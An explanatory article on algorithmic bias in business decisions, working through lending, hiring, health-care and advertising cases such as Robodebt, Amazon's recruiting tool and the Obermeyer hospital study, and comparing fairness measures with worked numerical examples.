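# Algorithmic bias in data-driven business: how it arises, how to measure it, and what it costs firms

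## What algorithmic bias means in data-driven business

An algorithm is biased when its outcomes or errors differ systematically between groups of people in ways that the groups' relevant characteristics do not justify. This matters to business because firms use algorithms to decide whom to hire, lend to, insure and advertise to, and often what prices to charge. Researchers in computer science, law, economics, marketing and information systems study algorithmic bias, but they do not all mean the same thing by "bias".

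Management researchers usually treat algorithmic bias as a problem within data-driven innovation, which means developing products, services or processes by analyzing data, including with machine learning. A lender that scores loan applicants is a simple but complete example.

### A lender that scores its applicants

Suppose a consumer lender has records of 50,000 past loans. Each record includes what the lender knew when the borrower applied (income, existing debts, late payments, address) and what happened afterwards. These records are the training data. The lender picks one outcome for a model to predict, such as whether the borrower defaulted within two years. This outcome is the target variable. A learning algorithm then looks for the combination of inputs that best reproduces the outcomes in the records. This is supervised learning. *Algorithmic bias in machine learning-based marketing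 models* (Akter, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2022) contrasts it with unsupervised learning, where the data have no target variable and the algorithm looks only for structure.

For each new applicant, the model predicts the chance of default, say 7%. The lender turns this prediction into a decision by setting a threshold, say 10%, and approving everyone below it. The threshold is a business choice. If the lender raises it to 15%, more people get loans and more loans go bad, even though the model hasn't changed.

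A proxy variable stands in for another variable, as a postcode can for race, so race may still influence the score after the lender deletes it from the records. The lender may also have bought its model from another firm. The firm that builds or sells a system is the vendor, and the firm that uses it to make decisions is the deployer. The deployer may know little about how the system works.

### Three senses of "bias"

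To a statistician, an estimate is biased when it misses the true value in the same direction on average. Say our lender trained its model on loans from a recession. The economy recovers, and the model goes on predicting a 12% default rate for applicants of whom 8% actually default. If the error is the same size for women and men, and both apply with the same spread of risk, the lender turns away good customers of both sexes at the same rate. It loses business, but neither group does worse than the other. (Machine-learning texts also use "bias term" for the constant b in a formula such as y = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Akter and colleagues warn against confusing it with unfairness.)

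Outside statistics, people more often use "bias" to mean an unequal outcome between groups. Suppose the lender's predictions are now right, so that among both women and men, 7% of the applicants given a 7% prediction default. The women who apply have lower incomes on average, so 60% of them fall under the threshold and are approved, compared with 75% of the men. The selection rate, which is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision, therefore differs by 15 percentage points without any statistical error.

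Whether that gap is algorithmic bias depends on whether income justifies it, and people disagree about this. The lender can say that income bears on repayment. A critic can answer that unequal pay produced the income gap. *Bias does not equal bias*, an article in the journal *Internet Policy Review*, distinguishes data that misrecord reality from data that correctly record an unequal society. Its main case is a system that the Austrian Public Employment Service announced in 2018 to predict unemployed people's chances of finding work. The entry "female" lowered a person's score, and people with the lowest scores were to get less support. If employers do treat women worse, such a prediction may well be accurate, and more accurate data would not solve the problem.

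Definitions of algorithmic bias differ on whether unequal outcomes are enough to show bias or whether the reasons for them also matter. *Algorithmic bias* (Kordzadeh and Ghasemaghaei, 2022), a review for information systems researchers, first describes bias as unequal benefit or disadvantage "without a justified reason", and later as a "systematic deviation from equality" in an algorithm's outputs. If equality means equal approval rates, a lender that systematically approves one group at a higher rate than another is biased under the later definition. Under the earlier one, it is biased only if the difference has no justified reason. Kordzadeh and Ghasemaghaei accept that people with different ideas of justice will measure different things.

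Unlawful discrimination is a legal conclusion, and it does not always coincide with statistical error or unequal outcomes. The law forbids discrimination on certain characteristics, such as race, sex, age or disability, and people who share one of them form a protected group. Suppose that women applying to our lender are better risks than men on average, and that the lender accepts men with a predicted risk of up to 10% but women only up to 7%. It might accept 70% of each group, with every prediction correct. Yet it would refuse a woman at 8% because of her sex while lending to a man with the same predicted risk, which a law against sex discrimination in lending forbids.

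Large gaps can also be lawful, either because the characteristic is not legally protected or because the lender has a good business reason. *Bias does not equal bias* gives education as an example of a characteristic that Austrian law does not protect. Under the US doctrine of disparate impact, a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effects, even without intent. Where that doctrine applies, selection rates of 75% and 60% could lead to an inquiry but would not determine its outcome.

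### Data, method and society

In the management literature, the best-known classification of the causes of unjustified gaps comes from *Algorithmic bias in data-driven innovation in the age of AI* (2021), a guest editorial by Shahriar Akter of the University of Wollongong and colleagues in the *International Journal of Information Management*. It divides the causes into data bias, method bias and societal bias. At our lender, data bias could be a shortage of past loans to recent immigrants, which makes the model's predictions about them less reliable. Method bias could be an analyst's decision to treat a chance correlation as a sign of risk. Societal bias could be loan officers' long-standing belief that women are unreliable borrowers.

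The categories overlap. If those loan officers rejected women for years, the records now reflect their belief, so the bias is both societal and in the data. *Bias does not equal bias* uses "societal bias" more narrowly, to mean only inequality that the data depict correctly.

Akter and colleagues give managers the task of correcting algorithmic bias. They call the ability this requires dynamic managerial capability, a term from strategy research. It covers what managers know, whom they know, how well they notice and reason about problems, and how they use these resources to change what the organisation does when conditions change. A lender therefore cannot leave bias to its data scientists, because choosing the target variable, setting the threshold and deciding whether to launch are management decisions.

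They reached this conclusion by combining a systematic literature review (a search of databases with fixed terms, followed by screening), a thematic analysis, which groups recurring ideas in the literature, and a single case study. *Addressing Algorithmic Bias in AI-Driven Customer Management* (Akter, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2021), a related review by an overlapping team, illustrates the procedure. It began with 3,033 papers and excluded 2,895 for relevance, duplication or quality. This kind of method shows how scholars write about bias, but not how often each source of bias causes trouble in working systems or whether firms with more capable managers build fairer ones. The group used a survey to study the question about managers in 2023.

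The categories have also changed. In 2022, Akter and colleagues studied marketing models, this time adding interviews with machine-learning professionals, and identified design, contextual and application bias, which they divided into ten parts. I would treat either list as a checklist of places to look for bias.

### Robodebt

The case in the 2021 editorial is Robodebt, the popular name for an automated scheme that the Australian government ran between July 2015 and November 2019 to recover overpaid welfare benefits. The clearest account of how it worked is in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia judgment that approved the first settlement of a class action over the scheme.

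A person's entitlement to benefits depended on their income in each fortnight, which they reported every fortnight to Centrelink, the agency that paid them. The tax office's own income records covered longer periods. Robodebt spread the tax office's total evenly over the fortnights under review and compared the result with what the person had reported.

Suppose a casual worker stays on one employer's books all year, earning $2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights and getting no shifts for the other 13. She claims benefits only in the second half of the year and truthfully reports no income. The full benefit is $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $200, so she correctly receives $600. Her tax record shows $26,000 for the year, which the system averages to $1,000 a fortnight. At that income she would be entitled to only $200, so the system finds an overpayment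 of $400 in each of the 13 fortnights. It calculates a debt of $5,200, although she owes nothing.

The system then sent a letter asking the person to confirm or update the income information. If the person didn't reply or the reply was insufficient, the system treated the averaged figure as correct and issued a debt. Many people struggled to find payslips and bank statements from years earlier. The government collected the debts by using private debt collectors, reducing later benefits and seizing tax refunds.

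According to the court, the government unlawfully asserted debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people and recovered about $751 million from about 381,000 of them. But a University of Queensland article, *How to avoid algorithmic decision-making mistakes*, gives $1.73 billion, and a July 2023 statement by the Prime Minister of Australia, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. The class action had about 648,000 members, including people whose debts were based on payslips and other real evidence.

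By 30 May 2017, a federal tribunal had rejected income averaging in about 29 decisions, which the government neither followed nor appealed to a court. In November 2019, the government conceded in a test case that a debt based on averaging was invalid. It then withdrew the debts, promised refunds, and in the 2021 settlement agreed to pay a further $112 million. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, reported in July 2023. It revealed documents that the claimants had never seen, including a warning from government lawyers in late 2014 that averaging might not comply with the legislation. Based on these documents, the claimants alleged deliberate or reckless misconduct by officials.

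That claim also settled without a trial. In June 2026 the Federal Court of Australia approved payments of up to $548.5 million more, of which $475 million is for compensation (*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, 2026). The new settlement also covers some bereaved relatives because there were, in the judge's words, "many documented cases" of deaths connected to a Robodebt.

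The New Daily (2026) put the cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. Adding the withdrawn debts to the two settlements gives about that sum. If the figure was calculated that way, it includes roughly $1 billion that the government never collected. Refunds and settlements alone come to about $1.4 billion.

### Is Robodebt evidence about machine learning in firms?

Robodebt fits the term "algorithmic bias" only in part. It had no training data or target variable. People wrote its averaging rule, and anyone can find the fault in it with simple arithmetic. A machine-learning system gets its rule from patterns in examples, so it can pick up a proxy for race that nobody chose or notices. Robodebt doesn't show how that kind of failure happens, but Akter and colleagues, in their customer management review, list it beside Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool and a medical algorithm that favoured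 white patients, as if all three were the same kind of case.

The setting also differs, because a refused borrower can try another lender, but a welfare recipient can't turn to another government, and hers can take the money from her tax refund.

Whether Robodebt was a case of bias at all is open to question. Its statistical errors fell systematically on some people and not others. Peter Whiteford, who examined income averaging for the Royal Commission, wrote in The Conversation that the method assumed stable earnings through the whole year, which is unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, particularly students. But the debts were unlawful because the government had no valid basis for them under social security law, not because they discriminated against a protected group.

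Two of Robodebt's faults can occur whether a rule is learned or written by hand. The first is using a quantity that is only close to the one that matters. A lender makes the same mistake if it divides a fruit picker's annual income by twelve, even if an algorithm learned the rest of the formula. The second is how the organisation behaved. According to the University of Queensland researchers, caseworkers had earlier treated a data match as something to check with the recipient or the employer. Robodebt removed that check and left recipients to prove the system wrong. The only risk in the agency's risk plan was having too few resources.

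The Robodebt case supports the claim that managers are the remedy less than it first appears to. The welfare package that contained the scheme was supposed to save $1.7 billion over five years, and officials had legal warnings before it began. They seem to have continued more because they lacked a reason to stop than because they couldn't see the problem. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) therefore looked partly outside the agency for a remedy, recommending a clear path to review for people affected by automated decisions, publication of the algorithms for expert scrutiny, and a body to audit such systems for fairness and bias.

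### What organisational researchers have tested

This framework is part of a wider literature on how people in organisations respond to biased systems. Kordzadeh and Ghasemaghaei searched for work from 2010 to 2019, found 227 articles, and kept 56 after discarding irrelevant and highly technical ones. Most of the 56 were conceptual. Most of the empirical ones recorded people's concerns or practitioners' needs, and few tested causes and effects.

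They built seven propositions from this material. The two central ones are that algorithmic bias lowers perceived fairness, and that perceived fairness makes people more willing to accept an algorithm's recommendations, think well of it and adopt the system. The other five are that the strength of these links varies with the individual, the task, the technology, the organisation and its environment. These people are mainly users inside the firm, such as the loan officer who sees the score, not the applicant.

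The chain is plausible, but it can fail. As the two authors point out, a loan officer who shares the prejudice in the scores may find them fair. An officer who cannot see the bias cannot react to it. In one experiment they cite, transparency raised perceived fairness when it revealed equal shares and lowered it when it revealed unequal ones. Evidence on whether people follow machine advice was thin and mixed. In one study, an AI's output clearly moved people's judgements of age and beauty in faces, while in another, risk scores barely changed people's predictions of who would reoffend.

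Kordzadeh and Ghasemaghaei explicitly leave their propositions for others to test. They also mention staff turnover and lost customers as possible costs of bias to a firm, but do not measure either. Experiments on perceived fairness have since become numerous enough for a systematic review of the empirical work alone, *Fairness perceptions of algorithmic decision-making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2022).

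## Finding where bias enters a system

A reviewer looking for bias will find it more practical to follow a system in the order in which a firm builds and uses it than to work from Akter's three headings for the causes of bias (data, method and society), which don't identify the records to open. The firm chooses what to predict, gathers records, trains a model, acts on the predictions and later retrains the model on the results. Bias can enter at any of these steps, and a test that detects it at one step can miss it at another.

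### Choosing what to predict

Firms often cannot record what they care about, so they predict something they can record. The best-documented example of this going wrong comes from American health care. Hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. The places are expensive, so they use commercial algorithms to find the patients who need them most. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one of these algorithms at a large academic hospital. They obtained its inputs, its scores and the patients' later medical records, a combination that outside researchers rarely get.

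The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm used one year's insurance claims to predict the cost of each patient's care the next year. It did not use race as an input. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically, and the hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

The algorithm was good at predicting costs. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and white patients $4,995. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, and white patients had 3.8. Both findings can be true because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including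 trouble getting to care, distrust of doctors and discrimination by doctors, but they cannot separate these with their data. Whatever the reason, a model that predicts spending correctly will, on average, rank Black patients below equally ill white patients.

According to the article's summary, removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. To get this figure, the researchers ran a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The swap relies on how ill people turned out to be, which can't be known in advance. The researchers also trained three models that differed only in their target variable. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted the cost of emergency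 visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions. The rise from 14.1% to 26.7% is a better guide than the simulation to what a developer can achieve by changing the target.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a target that combined health with cost, which cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

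A reviewer who only compared predicted costs with actual costs would have passed this algorithm. Signs of the problem appear when the reviewer compares groups of people with the same score on an outcome that the programme is meant to improve but the model did not predict. This kind of check can be done with little data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes a method for spotting a distorted target, which its developers tried on 1,024 patients, 3% of the data they had.

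The inputs can have the same fault as the target. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were significant predictors. These have little to do with strokes but identify people who see doctors often, so the model may work less well for people who do not. A reviewer can list the strongest inputs and ask a specialist why each should matter.

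### Past decisions as labels

A label is the value of the target variable in one record, such as "defaulted" or "hired". Some labels record events, while others record decisions by the firm's employees. A model trained on those decisions predicts what the employees would decide. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that hiring algorithms often learn from employment decisions or supervisors' ratings, both of which can reflect prejudice.

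Suppose that 800 men and 200 women, all equally qualified, applied to an employer over the past ten years. Recruiters hired 240 of the men (30%) and 30 of the women (15%). A model trained on these records, with sex as an input, will accurately reproduce the recruiters' hiring rates, giving a man a 30% chance of being hired and a woman a 15% chance.

The usual example is Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool, although the public knows less about it than the many retellings suggest. The story comes from a Reuters report, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), which relied on five anonymous people who had worked on the project or knew about it. According to them, Amazon set up a team in Edinburgh that built 500 models for different jobs and locations and trained them to recognise about 50,000 terms from past applicants' résumés. The tool gave candidates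 one to five stars. By 2015 the company had realised that its ratings for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The tool marked down graduates of two all-women's colleges and résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". It favoured verbs that were more common on men's résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

Dastin writes that Amazon's models learned from résumés submitted over ten years, most of which came from men, but he does not report what outcome the models predicted. If the label was whether Amazon had hired the person, the tool copied past hiring decisions. If the models looked for people who resembled earlier applicants, the main fault was that the data contained few women. The two faults need different remedies, and nobody has published enough to determine which one occurred.

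Neither Amazon nor Dastin's sources disclosed how large the gap in ratings was or how many women it affected. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates". Dastin's sources said that recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone, and Amazon did not dispute that they had looked. Bias may not have been the main reason Amazon ended the project, because the tool also recommended unqualified people for all sorts of jobs and its results were almost random. Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017.

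A reviewer can find this fault elsewhere by checking how the target variable is defined and who recorded its values. If a recruiter or manager used their own judgement, the reviewer can compare those judgements with a later result that the same person did not control, such as sales or error rates. If women rated "average" outsell men rated "average", the ratings are a poor label.

### Why deleting race or sex is not enough

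Amazon edited its programs to treat the offending terms neutrally. Dastin's sources said the models might still sort people in other ways that put women at a disadvantage. The example of the employer with 1,000 past applicants shows why this could happen.

Suppose the employer deletes the sex column and retrains the model. Of the 200 women, 100 mention a women's club or college, and none of the men do. Recruiters hired 15 of these 100 women and 255 of the other 900 applicants, or 28.3%. The new model therefore gives a score of 15% to anyone who mentions a women's club or college and 28.3% to everyone else. Women average 21.7% and men 28.3%, although the model has no record of anyone's sex.

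The employer now deletes those terms as well. The résumés still show part-time work, which 120 of the women and 80 of the men have done. If the recruiters treated part-timers no differently from others of the same sex, they hired 21% of the part-timers and 28.5% of the rest, because a larger share of the part-timers were women. The model learns this difference, and women's average is now 24%, against 27.8% for men. Each deletion has narrowed the gap, but it will not close until the remaining inputs, taken together, carry no information about sex. By then the employer may have deleted much of the information it needs about the applicants.

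A reviewer can measure how much the inputs reveal about race or sex by training a second model to predict either one from them. This requires keeping the race or sex data for testing, even if the main model never uses it. In *How Costly is Noise?*, a study of American credit scores, Blattner and Nelson (2021) ran such a test and found that machine-learning models were better than a simpler statistical model at identifying people who belonged to a minority or had a low income.

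But inputs that reveal race do not always do harm. If the labels are sound and the inputs mean the same thing for everyone, inferring a person's group would do little to improve the model's predictions. Blattner and Nelson cite earlier research in which the variables in typical credit-scoring models did not act as proxies for race. In the hospital case, searching for proxies would have missed the source of the bias, which was the target.

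### Thin files

Some groups get less accurate predictions because the records contain less about them. Lenders say that someone who opened a first credit card last year has a thin file, while someone with a mortgage, two old car loans and several cards has a thick one.

A hypothetical lender has 100 applicants with thick files and 100 with thin files. In each group, 80 would repay and 20 would default. The lender's model correctly sorts applicants into "good" and "bad" 90% of the time for thick files, but only 70% of the time for thin files. The lender approves everyone rated "good".

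| | Thick files | Thin files |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 72 | 56 |
| Would repay, refused | 8 | 24 |
| Would default, approved | 2 | 6 |
| Would default, refused | 18 | 14 |

Under the same rule, the lender has refused 10% of the good payers with thick files and 30% of those with thin files. It cannot close this gap by being stricter. Among approved applicants, 2.7% of those with thick files default, as do 9.7% of those with thin files, and both rates are below the 10% limit the lender used earlier. If it lowers the limit to 8%, it will refuse every applicant with a thin file, including all 80 who would have repaid.

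The thin-file estimate of 9.7% is closer to the overall average of 20% because the file contains so little information about the person. In Blattner and Nelson's model, a lender's estimate of an applicant is a weighted average of the available signals, such as the credit score, and the average of the applicant's group. The model weights each signal by its precision, which is one divided by the variance of its error, so the group average counts for more when the signals are noisier. Economists use the term "statistical discrimination" for judging a person partly by their group's average, which a lender can do without disliking the group.

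To find out whether this happens in practice, Blattner and Nelson used credit records of 50 million Americans from 2009 to 2017. They used names and addresses to infer who belonged to a minority. Their main measure of accuracy was the AUC, the chance that a score ranks a random person who repays above a random person who defaults. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. Among mortgage applicants, the AUC of a widely used credit score was 7% lower for minorities than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter than for everyone else.

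The study is valuable mainly because it tests several possible causes of the gap. Blattner and Nelson trained separate models for each group on a sample of 364,979 applicants, in case a single model fit the majority's pattern of default and missed the minority's, but the gap barely changed. They also reweighted the training data to count both groups equally, in case it contained too few minority applicants, but that did not help either.

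The content of the files did matter. The score's AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two credit accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two. They were also more likely to have defaulted before, which made their later behaviour harder to predict. Such differences explained 46% to 53% of the accuracy gaps. Most of the rest was among people who had never defaulted. Blattner and Nelson think unstable incomes may make a first default less predictable, but their evidence is only suggestive.

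They then estimated how the noise affects lending. Lenders approved about 35% of minority mortgage applicants and over 50% of others. If the credit score were as precise for minorities as for everyone else, the minority approval rate would rise by 8 percentage points, closing about half the gap. Equal precision would raise the approval rate for low-income applicants by only 0.8 points, so the study's headline claim that it could halve the disparities holds for minority approval rates but not for low-income ones. Unlike the measured accuracy gaps, these estimates depend on a model of competing lenders.

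A reviewer can compare accuracy across groups, first among all applicants and then among applicants with similar files. If the gap is smaller among applicants with similar files, a better algorithm will do little to close it, and the firm needs better information about the applicants on whom it has the least data.

### Outcomes the lender never sees

Rejected mortgage applicants have no repayment record for the mortgage they were denied, so Blattner and Nelson looked at how they did on their car loans and credit cards instead. A lender that retrains only on its own loans has no repayment data for the applicants it rejected, and an early mistake can last for years.

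Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications each year from the north of a city and 1,000 from the south, and 8% of the applicants in each area would default. The lender has already made many loans in the north but only 50 in the south, where six borrowers defaulted by bad luck, when four would have been typical. It approves applicants from areas with an estimated default risk below 10% and retrains its model every year.

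| | North: loans and defaults | North: estimated risk | South: loans and defaults | South: estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 and 80 | 8% | 50 and 6 | 12% |
| After year 1 | 2,000 and 160 | 8% | 50 and 6 | 12% |
| After year 5 | 6,000 and 480 | 8% | 50 and 6 | 12% |

Every year the lender turns away 920 southerners who would have repaid, and retraining never reveals the mistake. If the lender had underestimated the risk instead, new loans would have corrected the error. Suppose only two of the first 50 southern borrowers had defaulted. The lender would have estimated the risk at 4% and approved the next 1,000 applicants. About 80 of them would have defaulted, raising the estimate to 7.8%, close to the true rate. So over time, a lender that learns only from approved applicants corrects its underestimates of risk but not the overestimates that lead it to reject people. This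 most affects groups with few past loans, because chance is more likely to inflate the default rate in a small sample.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) proves that a lender that retrains its model only on people it accepted can end up arbitrarily far from the model it would reach with complete data, even if its decisions don't affect how people behave. The missing data on rejected people can also hide the bias from an audit. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that a comparison among accepted people misses any disparity among the rejected.

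Some developers check a model by scoring rejected applicants with it. *AI-BAAM* (2025), a study of credit scoring for small businesses in Malaysia, did this with a model trained on approved applicants. The model rated 256 of 264 rejected applicants as high risk and the other eight as medium risk. The study concludes that the rejections "were not arbitrary", but nobody observed whether any of the 264 would have repaid. The result shows that the model's ratings match the lender's decisions, which would also be true of our lender's model in the south.

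The direct remedy is to approve some people whom the model would refuse. If our lender makes 100 loans in the south and eight borrowers default, its record becomes 14 defaults in 150 loans, or 9.3%, which is low enough for it to start lending there. If more borrowers happened to default, it would need another round of these loans. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) studies how to limit the cost of such exploration, since some of the extra borrowers will default. Some financial technology companies already make loans to learn who repays, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business.

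Decisions can also change the applicants. In a lending model in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026), a borrower's credit score rises after repayment, falls after default and stays the same after a rejection. If repayment adds 10 points and default takes away 40, approval raises the expected score of someone with a 90% chance of repaying by five points, but lowers it by five for someone with a 70% chance. Approving more people from a disadvantaged group can therefore hurt some of them. *FairSense* (2025) describes a loop in which rejection also hurts, because the rejected person applies elsewhere and each new credit check lowers the score. Which effect is larger depends on the size of these penalties, so the models show what could happen, not what usually does. Blattner and Nelson raise the related possibility that people who cannot borrow cannot build up a long credit history,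 so the next lender also sees a thin file.

A reviewer should check how many new outcomes each group has added since the last retraining. A group that applies in large numbers but adds almost no outcomes is in the same position as the southerners.

### Prices and learning speeds in advertising

An advertiser can also end up treating groups differently because of what other firms are willing to pay to reach them. Anja Lambrecht of London Business School and Catherine Tucker of MIT showed this in *Algorithmic Bias?* (2019), a field test of an advert for careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They ran the advert on Facebook in 191 countries, targeting both men and women over 18, but Facebook showed it to over 20% more men than women.

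They considered several explanations for why fewer women than men saw the advert. Women who saw it were more likely than men to click on it, which suggests that lack of interest was not the cause. Women also used the platform enough to have seen it. The gap was unrelated to measures of women's education, employment and equality in each country, which suggests that the algorithm had not learned local attitudes.

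Price was the explanation that fit. Each time someone loads a page, the platform auctions the ad space to advertisers. Ads shown to women cost more on average, probably because women make more household purchases and retailers compete to reach them. If an advertiser will pay up to 20 cents for a click, and rivals have pushed the price to 19 cents for a man and 21 cents for a woman, the advertiser reaches only the man. An algorithm that buys the cheapest clicks will do this even if nobody designed it to favor men.

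The pattern also appeared on three other platforms. On Google, $181 bought about 38,000 views by men and 29,000 by women, according to a news report quoted in Marginal Revolution's *They modeled this* (2021). The reported cost of showing the advert was 19 cents for a man and 20 cents for a woman. These must be prices per click, since $181 would have bought fewer than 1,000 views at 19 cents each. A price difference of about 5% went with a 31% difference in views. Tucker told Scientific American that the same would apply to adverts for housing, insurance or jobs in banking.

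An advertiser can detect the imbalance by comparing views and prices by sex in the delivery report. Reading the platform's code would not have revealed it, because the code would have shown only an algorithm that keeps costs down. Correcting the imbalance is harder. Lambrecht and Tucker tried to run separate campaigns for men and women so they could spend more on reaching women, but the platform refused because US law bans job adverts aimed at one sex.

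Lambrecht and Tucker later found a different mechanism, which does not depend on price. A platform has to show a new advert to some people before it can tell whether anyone wants it. *Apparent algorithmic discrimination and real-time algorithmic learning in digital search advertising* (2024) gives an example with 300 Black people and 3,000 white people. If the platform needs 100 views in each group to learn that an advert is bad, a third of the Black group will see it, compared with only about 3% of the white group.

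In one experiment, researchers ran 865 campaigns on Google, each attached to searches for one full name. Half the names had a first name typical of Black Americans and half had one typical of white Americans. All the campaigns showed the same advert for government jobs. Click rates were low and almost equal, at 0.53% for Black names and 0.56% for white names. Yet after six weeks, 22% of the Black-name campaigns were still eligible to appear, against 11% of the white-name campaigns. People search for individual Black names less often, so Google had taken longer to classify the advert as low quality in those campaigns. Among names with similar numbers of searches, the difference disappeared.

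This is good evidence that platforms learn more slowly about small groups, but weaker evidence that people who search for Black names see more bad adverts overall. The average white-name campaign had 88 views and the average Black-name campaign had 13. Using Google's rough counts of monthly searches, that is about seven views per 1,000 searches for white names and three per 1,000 for Black names. The 33% and 3% in the example are therefore illustrative, not experimental results. Slow learning could also help a small group if the advert that lingers is useful. A reviewer can check for slow learning by measuring how long the system takes to collect enough responses from each group to choose between adverts.

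### When the model goes into use

A sound model can become biased when a firm uses it for a new purpose. The credit score that Blattner and Nelson studied predicts whether someone will fall seriously behind on a loan within two years. Employers, landlords and insurers also use credit scores, although a missed card payment may have little to do with how well someone would do a job. If one group has more missed payments but works just as well, an employer who screens on the score will turn away good workers from that group more often than good workers from other groups.

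A model's faults can differ from one use to another. Blattner and Nelson cite research on hiring which estimated that credit data were about equally noisy for minority and other applicants. Employers mostly look for past defaults, and among people who have defaulted, the accuracy gap between groups is small. A lender's audit of a credit score therefore cannot show whether the score is suitable for hiring.

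A system may also be used in conditions its developer did not anticipate. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) gives the example of automated video interviews in which an applicant's personality rating changed with their glasses or video background. An employer could test for this by submitting the same answers twice with different backgrounds.

Firms often rely on a person to catch such errors. The hospital study is one of the few that measured how well this works, because doctors who had the medical records could decide which of the flagged patients to enrol. They corrected very little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, while drawing patients at random from the same score bands would have given 18.3%, a difference small enough to be chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions within each band would have given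 26.9%.

Before relying on a model, a deployer should compare the vendor's account of what the model predicts, and for whom, with the decision it will inform. Once the model is in use, the deployer should count how often staff overrule its scores and for which groups. If staff almost never overrule them, their review offers little protection.

### What language models change

Most of these checks assume a model trained on a table of records with a clear target variable. A firm that asks a general-purpose language model to rank résumés may have no such table. The firm's instruction, perhaps "choose the strongest candidates", takes the place of the target. Without labels to inspect, a reviewer has to work out what the model treats as "strong" by changing one detail of a résumé at a time.

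The other steps change as well. The deployer usually cannot count how many women or older workers appear in the vendor's training text. Proxies become harder to remove, because a language model processes names, schools, hobbies and phrasing together. Amazon could at least edit its programs to neutralise a particular term, but deleting "women's" from a résumé before a language model reads it would leave the other possible proxies in place.

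Missing outcomes matter less at first if the vendor does not retrain the model on the firm's decisions, because the model cannot develop the feedback loop that shut out the southern borrowers. But it also will not learn from good hires or repaid loans. If the firm then fine-tunes the model (trains it further on the firm's records), past decisions and missing outcomes become a problem again.

More of the risk comes from deployment, because the vendor built the model for general use and may replace it at any time. A deployer's tests of one version do not cover the next. Researchers measure the size of any gap between groups by giving language models identical résumés under different names, since this reasoning alone cannot show it.

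## Choosing a measure of bias and calculating it

A reviewer who suspects bias has to decide which number to compare between groups. The choice matters because the same decisions can look fair by one measure and unfair by another.

Suppose 1,000 older people and 1,000 younger people apply to a lender, and 800 of the older applicants and 600 of the younger ones would repay. A real lender could not know this, but assuming it makes the arithmetic easy to follow.

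| | Older | Younger |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 720 | 540 |
| Would repay, refused | 80 | 60 |
| Would default, approved | 80 | 60 |
| Would default, refused | 120 | 340 |

A false positive here is an approved applicant who defaults, and a false negative is a refused applicant who would have repaid. Criminal justice studies usually call a high-risk rating "positive", so their false positives are people wrongly rated as high-risk. Anyone comparing figures across fields has to check which outcome each study calls positive.

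| Measure | Formula | Older | Younger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | approved ÷ all applicants | 80% | 60% |
| Impact ratio | selection rate ÷ highest group's selection rate | 1 | 0.75 |
| False negative rate | refused good borrowers ÷ all good borrowers | 10% | 10% |
| False positive rate | approved bad borrowers ÷ all bad borrowers | 40% | 15% |
| Precision | approved good borrowers ÷ all approved | 90% | 90% |

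The lender approves good borrowers of both ages at the same rate, and its loans to both age groups perform equally well. But a critic could correctly object that it approves far fewer young people, and that an older person who will default is nearly three times as likely to get a loan as a younger one.

### What each measure captures

Applicants who complain that people like them get fewer loans are talking about selection rates. A reviewer can calculate these, and the impact ratio, from the decisions and each applicant's group, without waiting to see who repays, so a badly chosen target variable cannot distort the calculation. But selection rates don't show whether the groups differed in anything relevant, or whether the lender picked the right people within each group. The lender could raise the selection rate for younger applicants to 80% by approving more of them at random.

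The false negative rate matters to people who would have repaid a loan but were refused one. It is hard to calculate because the lender does not see which refused applicants would have repaid. The false positive rate is hard to calculate for the same reason. How a false positive affects the person also depends on the decision. Being wrongly rated as dangerous is plainly bad for a defendant, while a borrower who gets a loan and defaults may be worse off than if the lender had refused.

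A lender can calculate precision using only the outcomes of approved applicants, which it already has. Reviewers use precision to test whether a lender holds one group to a higher standard. If approved younger borrowers repaid more often than approved older ones, the lender may have required more of younger applicants. But this inference can be wrong. The lender with thick and thin credit files had a precision of 97% for thick files and 90% for thin ones, which suggests leniency towards people with thin files, yet it refused three times as many of their good payers.

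Precision can also differ between groups when the lender's risk predictions are correct and it applies the same cut-off to everyone. For example, a lender might approve everyone with a default risk below 10%. If most approved older people have a risk of 2% and most approved younger people have a risk of 9%, a larger share of the older group's loans will be repaid.

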